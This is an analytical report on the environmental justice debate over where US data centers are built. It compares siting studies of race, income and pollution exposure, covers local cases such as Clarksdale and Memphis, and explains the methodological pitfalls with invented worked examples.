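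About 15 residents of Clarksdale, Mississippi, a majority-Black city of about 14,000, are suing the city over its rezoning of 648 acres, according to Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities. According to their complaint, a non-disclosure agreement kept the head of a local business group from telling the planning commission what the land was for. The commission backed the rezoning anyway, by four votes to two. The city attached conditions for any future data center, including a $5 million fee, limits on water use and a 1,000-foot buffer. Small governments can therefore make demands, although no developer has yet agreed to these.

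Access to the power grid is another possible explanation for where data centers are built that doesn't depend on race. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for investment in underserved communities, cites research by business professors at Rice and Harvard in *The Local Costs of the AI Boom*. The professors found that construction costs, network connections and reliable, affordable electricity matter more to hyperscale developers than tax breaks do. Masley suspects that most of the pollution harm comes from distant coal plants that supply data centers. If so, the people harmed most live near those plants, and the locations of data centers are a poor guide to who they are.

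In the South, though, the political weakness of rural places is hard to separate from race. Capital B writes that developers there have targeted "rural, majority-Black and low-income areas" where land is cheap and residents have less political power. Clarksdale fits all three descriptions. Its small government may explain why the city bargains badly, but not why the land it rezoned is closest to the Roundyard, a historic Black neighborhood. Even in Memphis, a large city, residents couldn't use zoning to keep xAI out because the building already stood on industrial land, ProPublica reports. Residents of Maricopa County, Arizona, and Prince William County, Virginia, have used zoning restrictions against such projects.

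The best test would compare equally small counties with similar land and electricity but different racial makeup. Comparing Colleton County with the whiter Georgia county that turned a data center away is an imperfect version of that test. Even if race made no difference in a larger sample, the broad claim about marginalized groups would still partly hold, because it includes people with little money or political power. A poor white county that gets a bad deal is evidence for that claim but against a purely racial version of it.

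### Small costs and wanted money

Masley argues that the harms of most data centers fade "into the background of the normal externalities of other large light industries". He asks critics to compare data centers with factories, farms and golf courses, and not to quote water use in millions of gallons without context. By his account, the world's largest cluster of data centers emits about as much PM2.5 into its county as one gas plant, though much more nitrogen oxide. Hao (2025) corrected a figure in her book *Empire of AI* for a Chilean data center's water use after Masley challenged it.

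Masley concedes that data centers will add meaningfully to US carbon emissions, that those built right next to homes cause noise, and that some raise electricity bills. He also makes an exception for Elon Musk's site in Memphis. In the podcast interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he said that it added unacceptable pollution to poor, already overburdened communities without the political power to resist. Advocates of the structural argument describe Memphis in almost the same terms, but they and Masley disagree about whether it is typical.

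For most other places, Masley asks whether residents would give up the tax revenue to be rid of the harm. He estimates that Loudoun County gets about $1.3 billion a year in tax revenue from data centers that take up roughly 3 percent of its land and use 10 percent of its water, and he doubts that residents would give up that revenue to be rid of them.

The trouble with this test is that some people may gain while others lose. Suppose a data center brings a county of 100,000 people $20 million a year, or $200 each, and costs the 500 people nearest to it $10,000 each in noise, illness and lost property value. The county gains four times as much as the neighbors lose, but the neighbors are much worse off unless the county gives them $5 million of the revenue. Economists call a cost priced when whoever causes it has to pay for it, but the payment can go to someone other than the person harmed.

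Memphis has tried to fix this. According to the Tri-State Defender, a 2025 ordinance reserves a quarter of the city's data center property tax for communities within five miles of the facilities, and in July 2026 Mayor Paul Young proposed how to use $3.28 million in revenue. But Memphis can't tax a data center in Mississippi, even though most people in the Southaven hotspot live in Tennessee. *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom* (Blackmore, 2026) reports that by August, after an unexpected fourth data center, city leaders were considering a one-year pause on new projects.

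Vince Williams, the mayor of Union City, Georgia, and a trustee of the African American Mayors Association, strongly supports data centers. In an op-ed for Rough Draft Atlanta (2025), he wrote that his city had been close to financial ruin 15 years earlier and that data centers "are not health-harmful developments". That claim is too broad, since some data centers run gas turbines beside homes. His argument about revenue is stronger. According to an article published by Union City (2026), Williams says data centers have let other towns cut property taxes, and he would like to abolish property taxes one day. According to the same article, a county authority gave Microsoft's $1.8 billion data center in Union City a $75 million tax break over ten years.

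Marcus Muhammad, the mayor of Benton Harbor, Michigan, returned from a conference with the same association saying that his city "somehow should be involved", according to Moody on the Market's *Benton Harbor Mayor sees potential benefits for Benton Harbor*. He pointed to the city's water filtration plant, since data centers need a lot of water. In *Data centers and AI are helping my Georgia city*, Owens (2026), the mayor of Mableton, writes that such projects bring "jobs, stronger tax bases, and transformational investments". Other mayors, who spoke to Straight Arrow for *The big reason small cities want data centers*, put less weight on jobs, and either had no job figures or agreed that the number was relatively small.

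In Clarksdale, where 55 percent of residents live in poverty, Commissioner Eddie Earl opposed a data center until he visited others in Mississippi and Georgia. He told Capital B that the city is in a financial crisis and that earlier investors stayed away because of crime and a lack of housing. At a public forum where most speakers were opposed, one resident prayed, "God, don't give us nothing that's going to harm us," and another said the rezoning might "break the generational cycle of poverty".

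Residents may not share their mayor's support for a data center. In majority-Black Bessemer, Alabama, Mayor Kenneth Gulley backed a $14.5 billion data center and signed a non-disclosure agreement with its developers. In September 2026, after 16 years in office, he lost to Louise Alexander, who appealed to voters partly because she was more cautious about the project, according to *A Massive Data Center Helped Topple a Mayor. What's Next?* (Blackmore, 2026). *Union City residents push back against proposed data center* (FOX 5 Atlanta) reports that dozens of residents met to organize against the proposal. In Prince George's County, whose leaders are also mostly Black, the Landover developer projects $13.7 million a year in local taxes. The activist Brandon Forester told The Daily Record (2026) that "Black faces in high places will not save us."

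Even real consent from a poor town is weak evidence that the terms are fair. If nobody else wants to invest in Clarksdale, its officials may accept a deal that a richer place would reject, as the structural argument predicts. Still, blocking the project wouldn't bring Clarksdale another investor, so an outsider who wants to protect the town from a bad deal has to consider how it would fare without the project.

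Business groups say the costs are manageable. The National Taxpayers Union's *Data Centers* says data centers' environmental impact is comparable to or less than that of other industries in similar places. In *What Communities Stand to Lose by Blocking Data Centers*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, advises communities to capture the benefits and manage the costs. *AI Data Centers* (2026), from the contractors' trade association SMACNA, makes a similar case and adds that most recent data centers build their own generating capacity and even lower consumers' bills. On-site generators can spare other customers the cost of new power plants, but they can also put exhaust next to people's homes, as they did in Southaven.

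Critics also doubt the economic benefits of data centers. The AI Now Institute writes that the industry justifies its tax breaks with promises of economic development that "fail to materialize". *A Data Center's Broken Promise Leaves a Historic Black Town Waiting* (Wright and Mahoney, 2026) reports that residents of Eatonville, Florida, the first all-Black municipality in the United States, still ask what they will gain from a data center on former school property. But News From The States reports that in Quincy, Washington, a once-poor farm town, property taxes from about 30 data centers pay for several new public buildings. NCRC says data centers can be a net benefit, but only if local leaders and residents organize to get one.

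If data centers usually left their host communities better off, a finding that they go to poor or Black neighborhoods would be good news for those neighborhoods, and a finding that they go to richer ones would show that poor places were missing out. Siting studies therefore can't show who is worse off without evidence of what the neighbors gain and lose.

### The facts in dispute

- **Siting:** Among places with similar land, power and network connections, do data centers still go disproportionately to Black, Hispanic or poor neighborhoods? If the gap disappears, today's developers are probably following infrastructure, and the question becomes how the infrastructure got there.
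- **New campuses:** Are hyperscale data centers going to the same kinds of neighborhoods as older urban facilities? If not, counts of existing buildings are a poor guide to the AI boom.
- **Exposure:** Who breathes the exhaust from on-site generators and from the power plants that supply the grid? The answer could differ between the two, and neither need match the population of the host tracts.
- **Typicality:** Is Memphis an extreme case, as Masley thinks, or an early example of what other cities will get?
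- **Bargaining:** Do small white counties get terms as bad as small Black counties do? If so, the size of the government matters more than race.
- **Money:** After tax breaks and any rise in electricity bills, do the people nearest a data center gain more than they lose, or does the gain go to others in the county?
- **Other countries:** Do the costs fall on poor or powerless groups where the history of land use and race is different?
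- **Rules:** When governments require cleaner generators, stricter zoning or payments to neighbors, does the unequal share of the burden shrink, or only the total?

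## Where data centers are built

Companies publish little about their data centers, so researchers rely on lists compiled by others. *Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting* (Ancona, Lauber Bonomo and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,283 facilities from a commercial directory. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used a database of 5,105 campuses that a data company, Aterio, assembled from press releases, permit filings, satellite images and other sources. The Multiracial Democracy Project's redlining report covers 5,291 data centers. The totals are close, but most of the facilities in the commercial directory are already running, while about three-quarters of the campuses in Aterio's database are due to open between 2026 and 2030.

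### In and around cities

Ancona and colleagues at NYU found that 97.5 percent of data centers are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. That figure overstates how urban data centers are, because these areas consist of whole counties around a city or town and can include a lot of farmland. Only 73.5 percent are in what the Census Bureau defines as an urban area, a densely settled core with at least 5,000 people or 2,000 homes. Most of the others are close by, since 92.9 percent of all data centers are inside an urban area or within five kilometers of one.

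Five metropolitan areas (Washington, Chicago, Dallas, New York and Phoenix) have nearly a third of the data centers, according to NYU Tandon. The Washington area has 610, or one in seven. But among cities with at least one data center, larger cities tend to have fewer per resident. A city with ten times the population of another typically has between five and six times as many data centers.

Ancona and colleagues compared 910 metropolitan and micropolitan areas to find out what attracts data centers. The best predictor was how much electricity an area's power plants can produce. In their model, an area one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) above average in generating capacity has about 3.8 times as many data centers as an otherwise similar average area. The same increase in IT employment goes with about twice as many data centers, and the same increase in broadband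 quality with about 1.6 times as many. Water shortages made no detectable difference. The researchers did not include race, so their results can neither confirm nor rule out a racial gap, but any explanation based on race also has to account for the strong effects of infrastructure.

The researchers did look at land prices and poverty, which matter to the structural argument that cheap land draws developers to poor districts. In a version of the model covering 2,137 counties, they found no clear link between land prices and the number of data centers. Poorer counties had slightly fewer data centers, by about 9 percent for each standard deviation of poverty. This is only weak evidence against the structural argument, because developers choose individual lots, and both prices and incomes vary widely within counties. The researchers also caution that their land prices come from a model fitted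 to 2010 data, and that many data centers rent space or reuse old buildings.

The finding about coal fits the structural argument better. Data centers are more common where coal plants have closed, probably because a closed plant leaves behind power lines and a grid connection that a developer can reuse. A 2022 federal policy designated certain areas for clean-energy investment because of coal closures. Those areas have 3.0 percent of operating data centers but 6.5 percent of the ones under development, so old industry does seem to attract some new data centers. But the figures don't cover who lives in those places, and 69 percent of the projects under development are outside every area the policy covers, whether for coal closures or for other reasons.

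### The racial gap among existing sites

The redlining report is the most direct test of whether race predicts where data centers are. It covers about 81,000 census tracts and compares majority-Black, majority-Hispanic and majority-Asian tracts with white ones in the same state. The odds ratios were 2.2, 2.6 and 4.2, respectively. Comparing within states was sensible because Virginia, Texas and California have about a third of the country's data centers, so a national comparison would partly reflect who lives in those states.

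Gault quotes the researchers' list of the factors they adjusted for: population, household income, education, land costs, distance to major transmission lines, and the state. Population density is not on the list, but the researchers introduce the list with "such as", so they may have adjusted for more. Leaving density out would be a serious gap. The Census Bureau draws tracts to hold similar numbers of people, so adjusting for population does little to separate a downtown tract from a rural one. Adjusting for land costs would partly account for the difference, since city land is expensive.

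Data centers are concentrated in and near big cities, where populations tend to be more diverse, so there is reason to expect a racial gap. The researchers stress that the gap persists despite this concentration, but that supports their finding only if they adjusted for how urban each tract is.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also found a racial gap among existing sites, using a different list and a simpler method. They grouped data centers by the year they opened or are due to open, then compared the host tracts from each period with all other tracts in the country. They made no statistical adjustments and counted each host tract once, regardless of how many data centers it has.

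| | Opened 2010–2023 | Opened 2024–2025 | Planned for 2026–2030 | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tracts | 728 | 142 | 705 | More than 84,000 |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | About $85,700 |
| Poverty rate | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| People per square kilometer | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | About 2,080 |
| Rural share of population | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |

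Census tracts that got a data center between 2010 and 2023 are 50 percent non-Hispanic white, compared with 58 percent for other tracts. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Yet the economists write in their abstract that data centers do not "systematically" go to communities with lower incomes, more poverty or fewer white residents. Their table supports this claim for income and poverty but not for race, at least for the data centers that opened before 2024.

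Later in the paper, the economists write that data centers opening from 2010 to 2027 are on average in tracts with lower white shares. Someone who read only the abstract would think that the two studies contradict each other about existing data centers, when both found the same kind of gap. A charitable reading is that "systematically" means "in every period", since the gap shrinks to three points for 2024 and 2025, which could be chance, and reverses for the planned sites. In many single years the difference is also too small to be statistically significant.

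Neither study shows whether the data centers or the current residents came first, either. The economists used the 2020 census for every period, so for a data center that opened in 2010, their data describe the people who lived in the area ten years later.

Most of the data centers behind these gaps aren't AI campuses. Those that opened between 2010 and 2023 average 21 megawatts of capacity, about a fifth of the average for those opening from 2024 to 2030. ABC News used the redlining report's result in its story about the planned campus in Augusta, Georgia, though the national odds ratio applies least well to that kind of data center.

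### Little sign of an income gap

The studies that looked at income or poverty did not find that data centers generally go to poor places. Tracts that got a data center between 2010 and 2023 have a median income 11 percent higher than other tracts, and the same poverty rate. For tracts that got one in 2024 or 2025, median income is 32 percent higher.

The older host tracts have higher average income but an ordinary poverty rate, which suggests that they are a mix of rich suburbs and poor city districts. Poverty rates also vary a little more among them than among other tracts. Loudoun County and south Memphis can therefore both fit the same national pattern, and the near-normal average does not describe conditions in the poorer places.

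Density probably explains much of the income result. According to Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, incomes rise from dense city tracts out to the suburbs, peak at roughly 500 people per square kilometer, and fall again in the countryside. The tracts that got data centers in 2024 and 2025 average 610 people per square kilometer, close to the peak. Developers looking for suburban land with good power and network connections would end up among well-off people even if they ignored income.

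The national study behind the Consumer Federation of America (2025) article supports the same conclusion, since it found about as many data centers in socially vulnerable census tracts as would be expected by chance.

Black and Hispanic neighborhoods are poorer on average than white ones, so a racial gap might be expected to come with an income gap. Part of the reason it doesn't may be that some of the biggest clusters are in places that are both diverse and rich. The San Jose area has 130 data centers, according to NYU Tandon, and like Loudoun County it has high incomes and many Asian residents. Such places could explain some of the high odds ratio for majority-Asian tracts, but not the whole racial gap, because the redlining study also found higher odds for majority-Black and majority-Hispanic tracts, and the gaps remained after adjusting for income.

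This finding counts against versions of the structural argument that treat poverty as the main cause. If developers mainly sought out people too poor to resist, host tracts should be poorer than average. The finding fits better with an argument about race and infrastructure, such as the redlining researchers' point about transmission lines. It would also fit a non-racial explanation in which developers follow networks and customers into diverse metropolitan areas.

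### The planned sites are whiter and more rural

Developers plan to build far more data centers than they have built so far. In the database that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used, an average of 7 a month opened from 2010 to 2025, and 65 a month are due to open from 2026 to 2030. Virginia led the country from 2023 to 2025 with about 30 new data centers a year. Texas is due to get about 155 a year from 2028 to 2030.

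The tracts where data centers are planned are 60 percent white, compared with 58 percent elsewhere. The gap is statistically significant but small, and it comes from the sites due in 2028 or later. Rural America is much whiter than the country as a whole, so 60 percent isn't high for tracts where 41 percent of residents are rural. The planned sites are clearly in less crowded places, but calling those places "white" overstates the difference.

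The redlining researchers reached a similar conclusion by sorting data centers by type. Gault reports that most hyperscale data centers that come with promises of large economic benefits are in white rural communities. The economists sorted by date instead, but the planned sites are large enough that many must be hyperscale.

The planned host tracts still have a median income 7 percent higher than other tracts, and a lower poverty rate. But the income advantage shrinks through the second half of the decade, and by 2029 incomes in the host tracts are about the same as elsewhere, probably because developers are moving past the rich suburbs into the countryside, where incomes are lower. If this continues, data centers could end up in places that are poorer than average. Those places would more often be white than the neighborhoods environmental justice advocates usually have in mind.

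The planned sites are also clustered. At 65 a month for five years, about 3,900 data centers would open in 705 tracts, an average of more than five per tract, compared with about 1.4 for 2010 to 2023. A count of host tracts can obscure how heavily the boom would fall on a few rural areas, because a tract with a dozen campuses counts the same as a tract with one.

Even with a national average of 60 percent white, many rural places that attract data center developers can have large Hispanic or Black populations. Cheap hydroelectric power has long drawn companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to central and eastern Washington State. Grant County, which includes Quincy, is 45 percent Hispanic, and 37 percent of the county's energy goes to data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. Developers have also looked for land in Clarksdale, Mississippi,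 and Colleton County, South Carolina, both small places with large Black populations.

Some of the announced sites will never open, and those may not be typical. If whiter communities are more likely to block a project, as the Georgia county did before the developer turned to Colleton, the data centers that companies build would be in less white places than the ones they announce. The economists assume that the announced sites are a fair guide to where the finished ones will be, which is a reasonable starting point but would be wrong in that case.

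### Who lives within a mile

Counting only the people who live in a data center's census tract can miss those across the street, because a tract boundary can run along the road. Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, instead looked at everyone within one mile. They studied 550 data centers for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a group that tracks federal environmental data. Their list came from an archived Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tool, so it covers only sites the agency regulates under laws such as the Clean Air Act, which are just under 10 percent of all US data centers.

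The neighbors of these sites were disproportionately people of color compared with the national median, but usually not disproportionately low-income. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found the same pattern for older sites, using a separate list and a different definition of neighborhood. The national median is a crude comparison, however, because the area around almost any kind of urban building would have a higher share of people of color than the median American neighborhood.

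Hampton and Nost also found that the air near these data centers was worse than the national median, and that within the one-mile rings it was worse in neighborhoods with more people of color. Their air quality figures cover pollution from all sources, including traffic, so they cannot show how much comes from the data centers.

The claim that four million people live within a mile of a data center also comes from the same study. The figure covers only people near the 550 regulated sites, so the number for all US data centers is at least that high and probably higher. Multiplying by ten would not give the full number, because data centers cluster and many people live near several of them.

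Four million people live within a mile of the 550 sites in this study, or about 7,300 per site. A circle with a one-mile radius covers about 8 square kilometers, so the average density is roughly 900 people per square kilometer, or more if the circles overlap. The tracts due to get data centers by 2030 average 383 people per square kilometer, so a typical new campus should have fewer people living nearby than the sites in this study, although the campus may be several times as large.

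Other writers have repeated the claim in stronger terms. An article in Black Agenda Report about the proposed data center in South Carolina's ACE Basin cites the four million figure and adds that living so close exposes people to elevated diesel exhaust. Hampton and Nost found higher diesel pollution in these neighborhoods but did not trace it to the data centers. The article also calls the communities closest to data centers "overwhelmingly" non-white, but Hampton and Nost used that word only for the more polluted neighborhoods within the one-mile rings. The proposed campus is on timberland in a rural county, so the study's mostly urban sites are a poor guide to who would live beside it.

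### Washington State and Georgia

Studies of a single state can avoid one weakness of national studies, because they compare places with the same state laws and often the same utilities. Front and Centered, a nonprofit in Washington State, studied 81 data centers there. The state has no official list, so the group compiled its own and matched it with the state's map of environmental health disparities, which combines pollution with poverty, race and other characteristics of residents.

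More than half of the data centers were in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of color, according to Inside Climate News. How far this departs from an even spread depends on how many tracts count as "highest." If they are the top tenth, they have more than five times as many data centers as an even spread would give them. If they are the top four-tenths, the excess is small.

The health result is easier to judge. Nearly half of the 81 data centers were in tracts that score 7 or above on the map's scale of 1 to 10. Each score covers a tenth of the state's tracts, so an even spread would put 40 percent of the data centers there. The excess is perhaps seven data centers, which chance could easily produce. The scale also combines many factors, so we can't tell from a high score whether a tract's residents are poor, its air is dirty, or both.

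Front and Centered used its findings to argue for a moratorium on hyperscale data centers in Washington. That argument depends little on the statewide count, since the group's concerns about power, water and electricity bills would apply even if data centers were evenly spread. The count is more useful for showing where the state's data centers are than for explaining why they are there, because a diverse tract near Seattle and a Hispanic farming area near a dam may have them for different reasons.

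Georgia would be a good place to test the claim more closely. It ranks third among the states for data center capacity expected by the end of 2030, behind Texas and Virginia, in the database that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used. Cases within the state differ: Union City's mayor wants more data centers, residents of a mostly Black development in Augusta learned of one after its approval, and a majority-white county turned one away. *Mapping Data Center Development Using Urban's Spatial Equity Data Tool* (John and colleagues, 2026) maps where companies are building across the state. The tool, from the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, D.C., compares the residents of places that have a given feature, such as a data center, with the residents of the wider area. A statewide map can help show which of the three cases is typical, but not why developers chose the sites.

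### The studies side by side

| Study | Sites | Unit and comparison | Race | Income or poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiracial Democracy Project | 5,291 data centers | About 81,000 tracts; white tracts in the same state | Odds ratios of 2.2 for majority-Black tracts, 2.6 for majority-Hispanic, 4.2 for majority-Asian | Racial gap remains after adjusting for income |
| Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, opened 2010–2023 | 728 host tracts | All other US tracts | 50% white, against 58% | Income 11% higher; same poverty rate |
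| Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, planned for 2026–2030 | 705 host tracts | All other US tracts | 60% white, against 58% | Income 7% higher; poverty 11%, against 14% |
| Hampton and Nost | 550 EPA-regulated data centers | People within one mile; national median | More people of color | Usually not poorer |
| Front and Centered, reported by Inside Climate News | 81 data centers in Washington State | Tracts ranked within the state | More than half in tracts with the highest shares of people of color | Only as part of a health score |
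| Ancona and colleagues | 4,283 data centers | 2,137 counties, compared with each other | Not included | Slightly fewer data centers where poverty is higher |

The evidence for a racial gap among existing sites is fairly strong. Four studies found one using different lists of data centers and different definitions of a neighborhood, so a mistake in any one list is unlikely to explain it. But none of the four clearly compares host neighborhoods with others that are equally urban, so the gap may result more from data centers being built in cities than from how developers treat the people who live there.

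Nearly all the studies that examine income find that data centers have not been built mainly in poor places. The evidence on location therefore gives good support to the "minority" part of the claim that the burden falls on "poor and minority communities", but very little to the "poor" part. The claim could still be true of pollution or electricity bills, which affect people who live nowhere near a data center.

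The shift toward whiter, more rural land is less well supported, because the evidence comes largely from one database of announcements and the redlining researchers' finding about hyperscale sites. Even if every planned data center opens, the older pattern won't disappear, because most of the existing buildings will still be there. The economists' figures for all three periods average out to about 55 percent white in host tracts, compared with 58 percent elsewhere. This average counts a tract more than once if it gets data centers in more than one period. The racial gap between host tracts and others would shrink from eight percentage points to about three, even though the newest and largest campuses were going to slightly whiter places than average.

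## Why siting studies disagree and what they cannot show

Researchers who study whether data centers are built in minority neighborhoods must decide what distance counts as near, which places to compare, and whether a small server building counts as much as a 100-megawatt campus. Changing one of these choices can make a racial gap appear or disappear, even when the data center locations are the same. Environmental justice researchers learned this in a dispute over hazardous waste that began almost forty years ago.

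### The dispute over hazardous waste

*Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, published in 1987 by the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice, compared zip code areas and found that people of color and low-income communities across the country bore disproportionate environmental burdens. *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (Bullard, Mohai and colleagues, 2008) credits it with sparking a national grassroots movement. In 1994 Douglas Anderton and colleagues compared census tracts, which are usually smaller than zip code areas, and found no consistent racial gap between tracts with a commercial hazardous waste facility and tracts without one.

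Both results could be right for the areas the studies used. Suppose a waste facility stands on the boundary between two tracts of 4,000 people each, one 30 percent minority and the other 70 percent. If the facility's address is in the first tract, a host-tract study records its neighbors as 30 percent minority and puts the second tract in the comparison group, along with neighborhoods hundreds of miles away. A study that instead drew a circle around the facility might take in half of each tract, and would then record the neighbors as 50 percent minority.

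In *Reassessing racial and socioeconomic disparities in environmental justice research* (2006), Paul Mohai of the University of Michigan and Robin Saha of the University of Montana found that 71 percent of the country's commercial hazardous waste facilities were within half a mile of the boundary of their host census tract, and 49 percent within a quarter of a mile. Host tracts ranged from 0.07 to 7,521 square miles, so a resident of one might live across the street from the facility or more than an hour's drive away. Neighboring tracts also resembled the host tracts more than they resembled distant ones, so counting them as unexposed hid part of the racial and socioeconomic disparities.

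Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, then applied both methods to the same 319 facilities, which opened between 1966 and 1995. When they drew a three-kilometer circle around each facility, they found a racial gap at the time of opening in all six five-year periods. When they compared census tracts containing a facility with other tracts, they found almost no gap. Both analyses used the same facilities and censuses, so the difference came from the method alone. Chakraborty, Maantay and Brender (2011) had also called for distance-based methods in their review of two decades of research on who lives near hazards.

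Distance-based methods measure proximity better, but a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean more discrimination. Mohai and Saha's comparison group was everyone living more than three kilometers from a facility, including rural residents. The variables they list for their statistical models cover property values, education, occupation and race, but not population density. One facility could also put several neighboring tracts into the host group. Neighboring tracts tend to be alike, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

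Measuring by distance instead of by host tract could move the results for data centers in either direction. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found a racial gap among older sites even with host tracts, the method that missed the gap for hazardous waste, so the true gap around those sites may be larger. The planned sites are harder to judge because a rural tract can cover a large part of a county. If a campus is built beside a small Black settlement in a mostly white tract, a host-tract study counts the surrounding community as mostly white. Hampton and Nost, who used a one-mile radius, warn that their results might change at shorter or longer distances. No single distance suits every kind of harm, because exhaust travels much farther than noise.

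### Compared with whom

Hampton and Nost ranked neighborhoods near data centers by air pollution, both nationally and within each state. In the national ranking, they found no significant link between a neighborhood's share of low-income residents and its pollution. In the state ranking, poorer neighborhoods tended to have more NO2 and diesel soot. This can happen when poorer states have cleaner air, because a poor neighborhood in a mostly rural state can rank low for pollution nationally but high within the state. The gap between white residents and people of color, however, was less pronounced within states than nationally.

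The state ranking is more useful to a state regulator, who can't do anything about the air elsewhere, while the national ranking is better for describing how pollution is distributed across the country. But a comparison within one state, like the one in the redlining report, still includes very different places. Chicago and the farmland of southern Illinois differ in race, density and almost everything that matters to a data center developer. A comparison within one metropolitan area would remove more of these differences.

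Researchers also have to choose between averages and thresholds. A set of 100 host tracts that are each 50 percent white has the same average as a set of 100 in which half are 90 percent white and half are 10 percent white. But a researcher who counts tracts where whites are a clear minority will find none in the first set and 50 in the second. Thresholds lose information too. A count of majority-Black tracts treats a tract that is 51 percent Black the same as one that is 95 percent Black, and leaves out one that is 49 percent Black.

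Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues report both averages and how much the tracts vary. Among tracts that got a data center between 2010 and 2023, the white share of the population has a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, compared with 29 for other tracts. These host tracts are therefore somewhat more alike in racial makeup, which suggests that many are mixed and fewer are almost entirely white or almost entirely non-white. This does not fit well with the idea that data centers are concentrated in segregated Black neighborhoods, although some host tracts could still be in such neighborhoods.

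The redlining study used majority thresholds for its main odds ratios, but it also reports, in a passage Gault quotes, that the odds of hosting rise as the Black, Hispanic and Asian shares of a neighborhood increase. The finding therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of threshold. Reporting the groups separately was also right, because a single non-white share would have combined well-off Asian suburbs with poor Black districts, and residents of the two have very different means of fighting a project.

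### Buildings, megawatts and missing sites

Using data from 2018 and 2019, Rice Business' *What really drives data center location decisions* found that third-party data centers, which serve outside customers, cluster in dense cities, where their customers want them close by. It also found that cloud providers put massive sites in a small number of less crowded regions, where land, electricity and construction are cheaper. This split between city buildings and rural campuses is older than the AI boom. A count of buildings mostly reflects the city pattern, and counting megawatts instead gives the rural one more weight.

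Counting megawatts is difficult because companies often don't disclose them. The database that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used has power figures for only about half of its campuses. They filled in the rest with the average for the same state and year or, for roughly 12 percent of data centers, the average for the year alone. This is reasonable for a national total but risky for comparing neighborhoods. If neither has a power figure, a small building in central Dallas and a huge rural campus due to open in Texas the same year get the same estimate, which erases the difference in size that a megawatt count should capture.

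Megawatts are also an imperfect measure of harm, since a large campus may have few neighbors. Between 2010 and 2023, the average data center was 21 megawatts and the average host tract had 1,534 people per square kilometer. Planned sites average about 100 megawatts, in tracts with 383 people per square kilometer. At those densities, about 12,500 people would live within a mile of an older site and 3,100 within a mile of a planned one. Multiplying people by megawatts gives about 260,000 for the older site and 310,000 for the planned one. This very rough calculation suggests that the planned sites' larger size and smaller number of neighbors nearly cancel out. A study that counts only power or only people will exaggerate the difference between older and planned sites.

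A list of announced sites describes what companies hope to build. If every site in the economists' database opened on schedule, US data centers would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. The consulting firm McKinsey projects 606. If McKinsey's projection is even roughly right, most of the announced capacity won't be running by then, and the finding that planned sites are in slightly whiter areas than average could change a lot depending on which ones are built.

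Lists of operating sites can leave out the ones that closed. Mohai and Saha started with waste facilities that were still operating in 1999. If white neighborhoods had forced more of their facilities to close before then, the remaining ones would exaggerate the racial gap at the time of opening. The data center database has a similar weakness because it doesn't record closures.

The data centers missing from a list may be in different kinds of places from the listed ones, which would bias any study that relies on the list. A company that rents out server space wants customers to find it, while a company building for its own use may prefer secrecy. Lists compiled from advertisements would then miss more rural campuses than city buildings. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues note that even basic facts about individual sites, such as water use, are often unavailable, and they treat these gaps as part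 of the dispute over data centers.

### One map with four answers

In an invented country with 8,000 majority-white tracts and 1,000 majority-Black ones, developers ignore race. Each urban tract has a 4 percent chance of hosting a data center, and each rural tract has a 0.8 percent chance. Each urban data center uses 20 megawatts, and each rural one uses 100.

| Tracts | Number | Share that host | Host tracts | Total megawatts |
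|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-white, urban | 3,000 | 4% | 120 | 2,400 |
| Majority-white, rural | 5,000 | 0.8% | 40 | 4,000 |
| Majority-Black, urban | 875 | 4% | 35 | 700 |
| Majority-Black, rural | 125 | 0.8% | 1 | 100 |

Four researchers could describe this country accurately and seem to contradict one another:

- Of the majority-Black tracts, 36 host and 964 do not. Of the majority-white ones, 160 host and 7,840 do not. The odds ratio is (36 ÷ 964) ÷ (160 ÷ 7,840) = 1.83, so Black neighborhoods have nearly twice the odds of hosting.
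- Of the 196 host tracts, 160 are majority-white, so 82 percent of the places that host data centers are white neighborhoods.
- Among urban tracts, Black and white neighborhoods host at the same rate, and the same is true among rural tracts. The racial gap vanishes in both comparisons.
- White tracts host 6,400 megawatts, or 0.8 per tract. Black tracts host 800 megawatts, which is also 0.8 per tract.

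The difference between urban and rural areas entirely explains the first result. Data centers are more common in cities, and nationally 87.5 percent of majority-Black tracts are urban, compared with 37.5 percent of majority-white tracts.

An incomplete list of data centers could also distort the results. If researchers found 90 percent of the urban data centers but only 60 percent of the rural ones, their odds ratio would rise from 1.83 to about 1.98, even though developers had built in the same places.

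Combining urban and rural tracts can also make a small but real racial difference look large. Suppose seven more urban Black tracts get a data center, so that 42 of the 875 host one. The overall odds ratio rises to 2.2, the same as the redlining report's figure for majority-Black neighborhoods, but the odds ratio among urban tracts alone is about 1.2. The overall ratio is higher because it also reflects the large difference between cities and the countryside.

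The example illustrates the problem but does not refute any study. The redlining researchers still found a gap after adjusting for land costs and other factors that partly distinguish cities from the countryside.

In the invented country, Black residents' tracts host data centers more often, 3.6 percent of the time against 2 percent, even though the gap vanishes once we adjust for urban location. If each data center harms its own tract about equally, the burden is unequal, and the adjustment doesn't reduce that inequality. To see who bears the burden, it makes sense to start with the unadjusted numbers. The adjusted ones help explain why the burden is unequal.

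### What adjusting for power lines removes

Whether an adjustment helps depends on the history that produced the numbers. In another invented case, half of 1,000 Black tracts and a fifth of 1,000 white tracts are near a major power line. Data centers are built in 6 percent of the tracts near a line and 2 percent of the others.

- Black tracts: 500 × 6% + 500 × 2% = 40 hosts.
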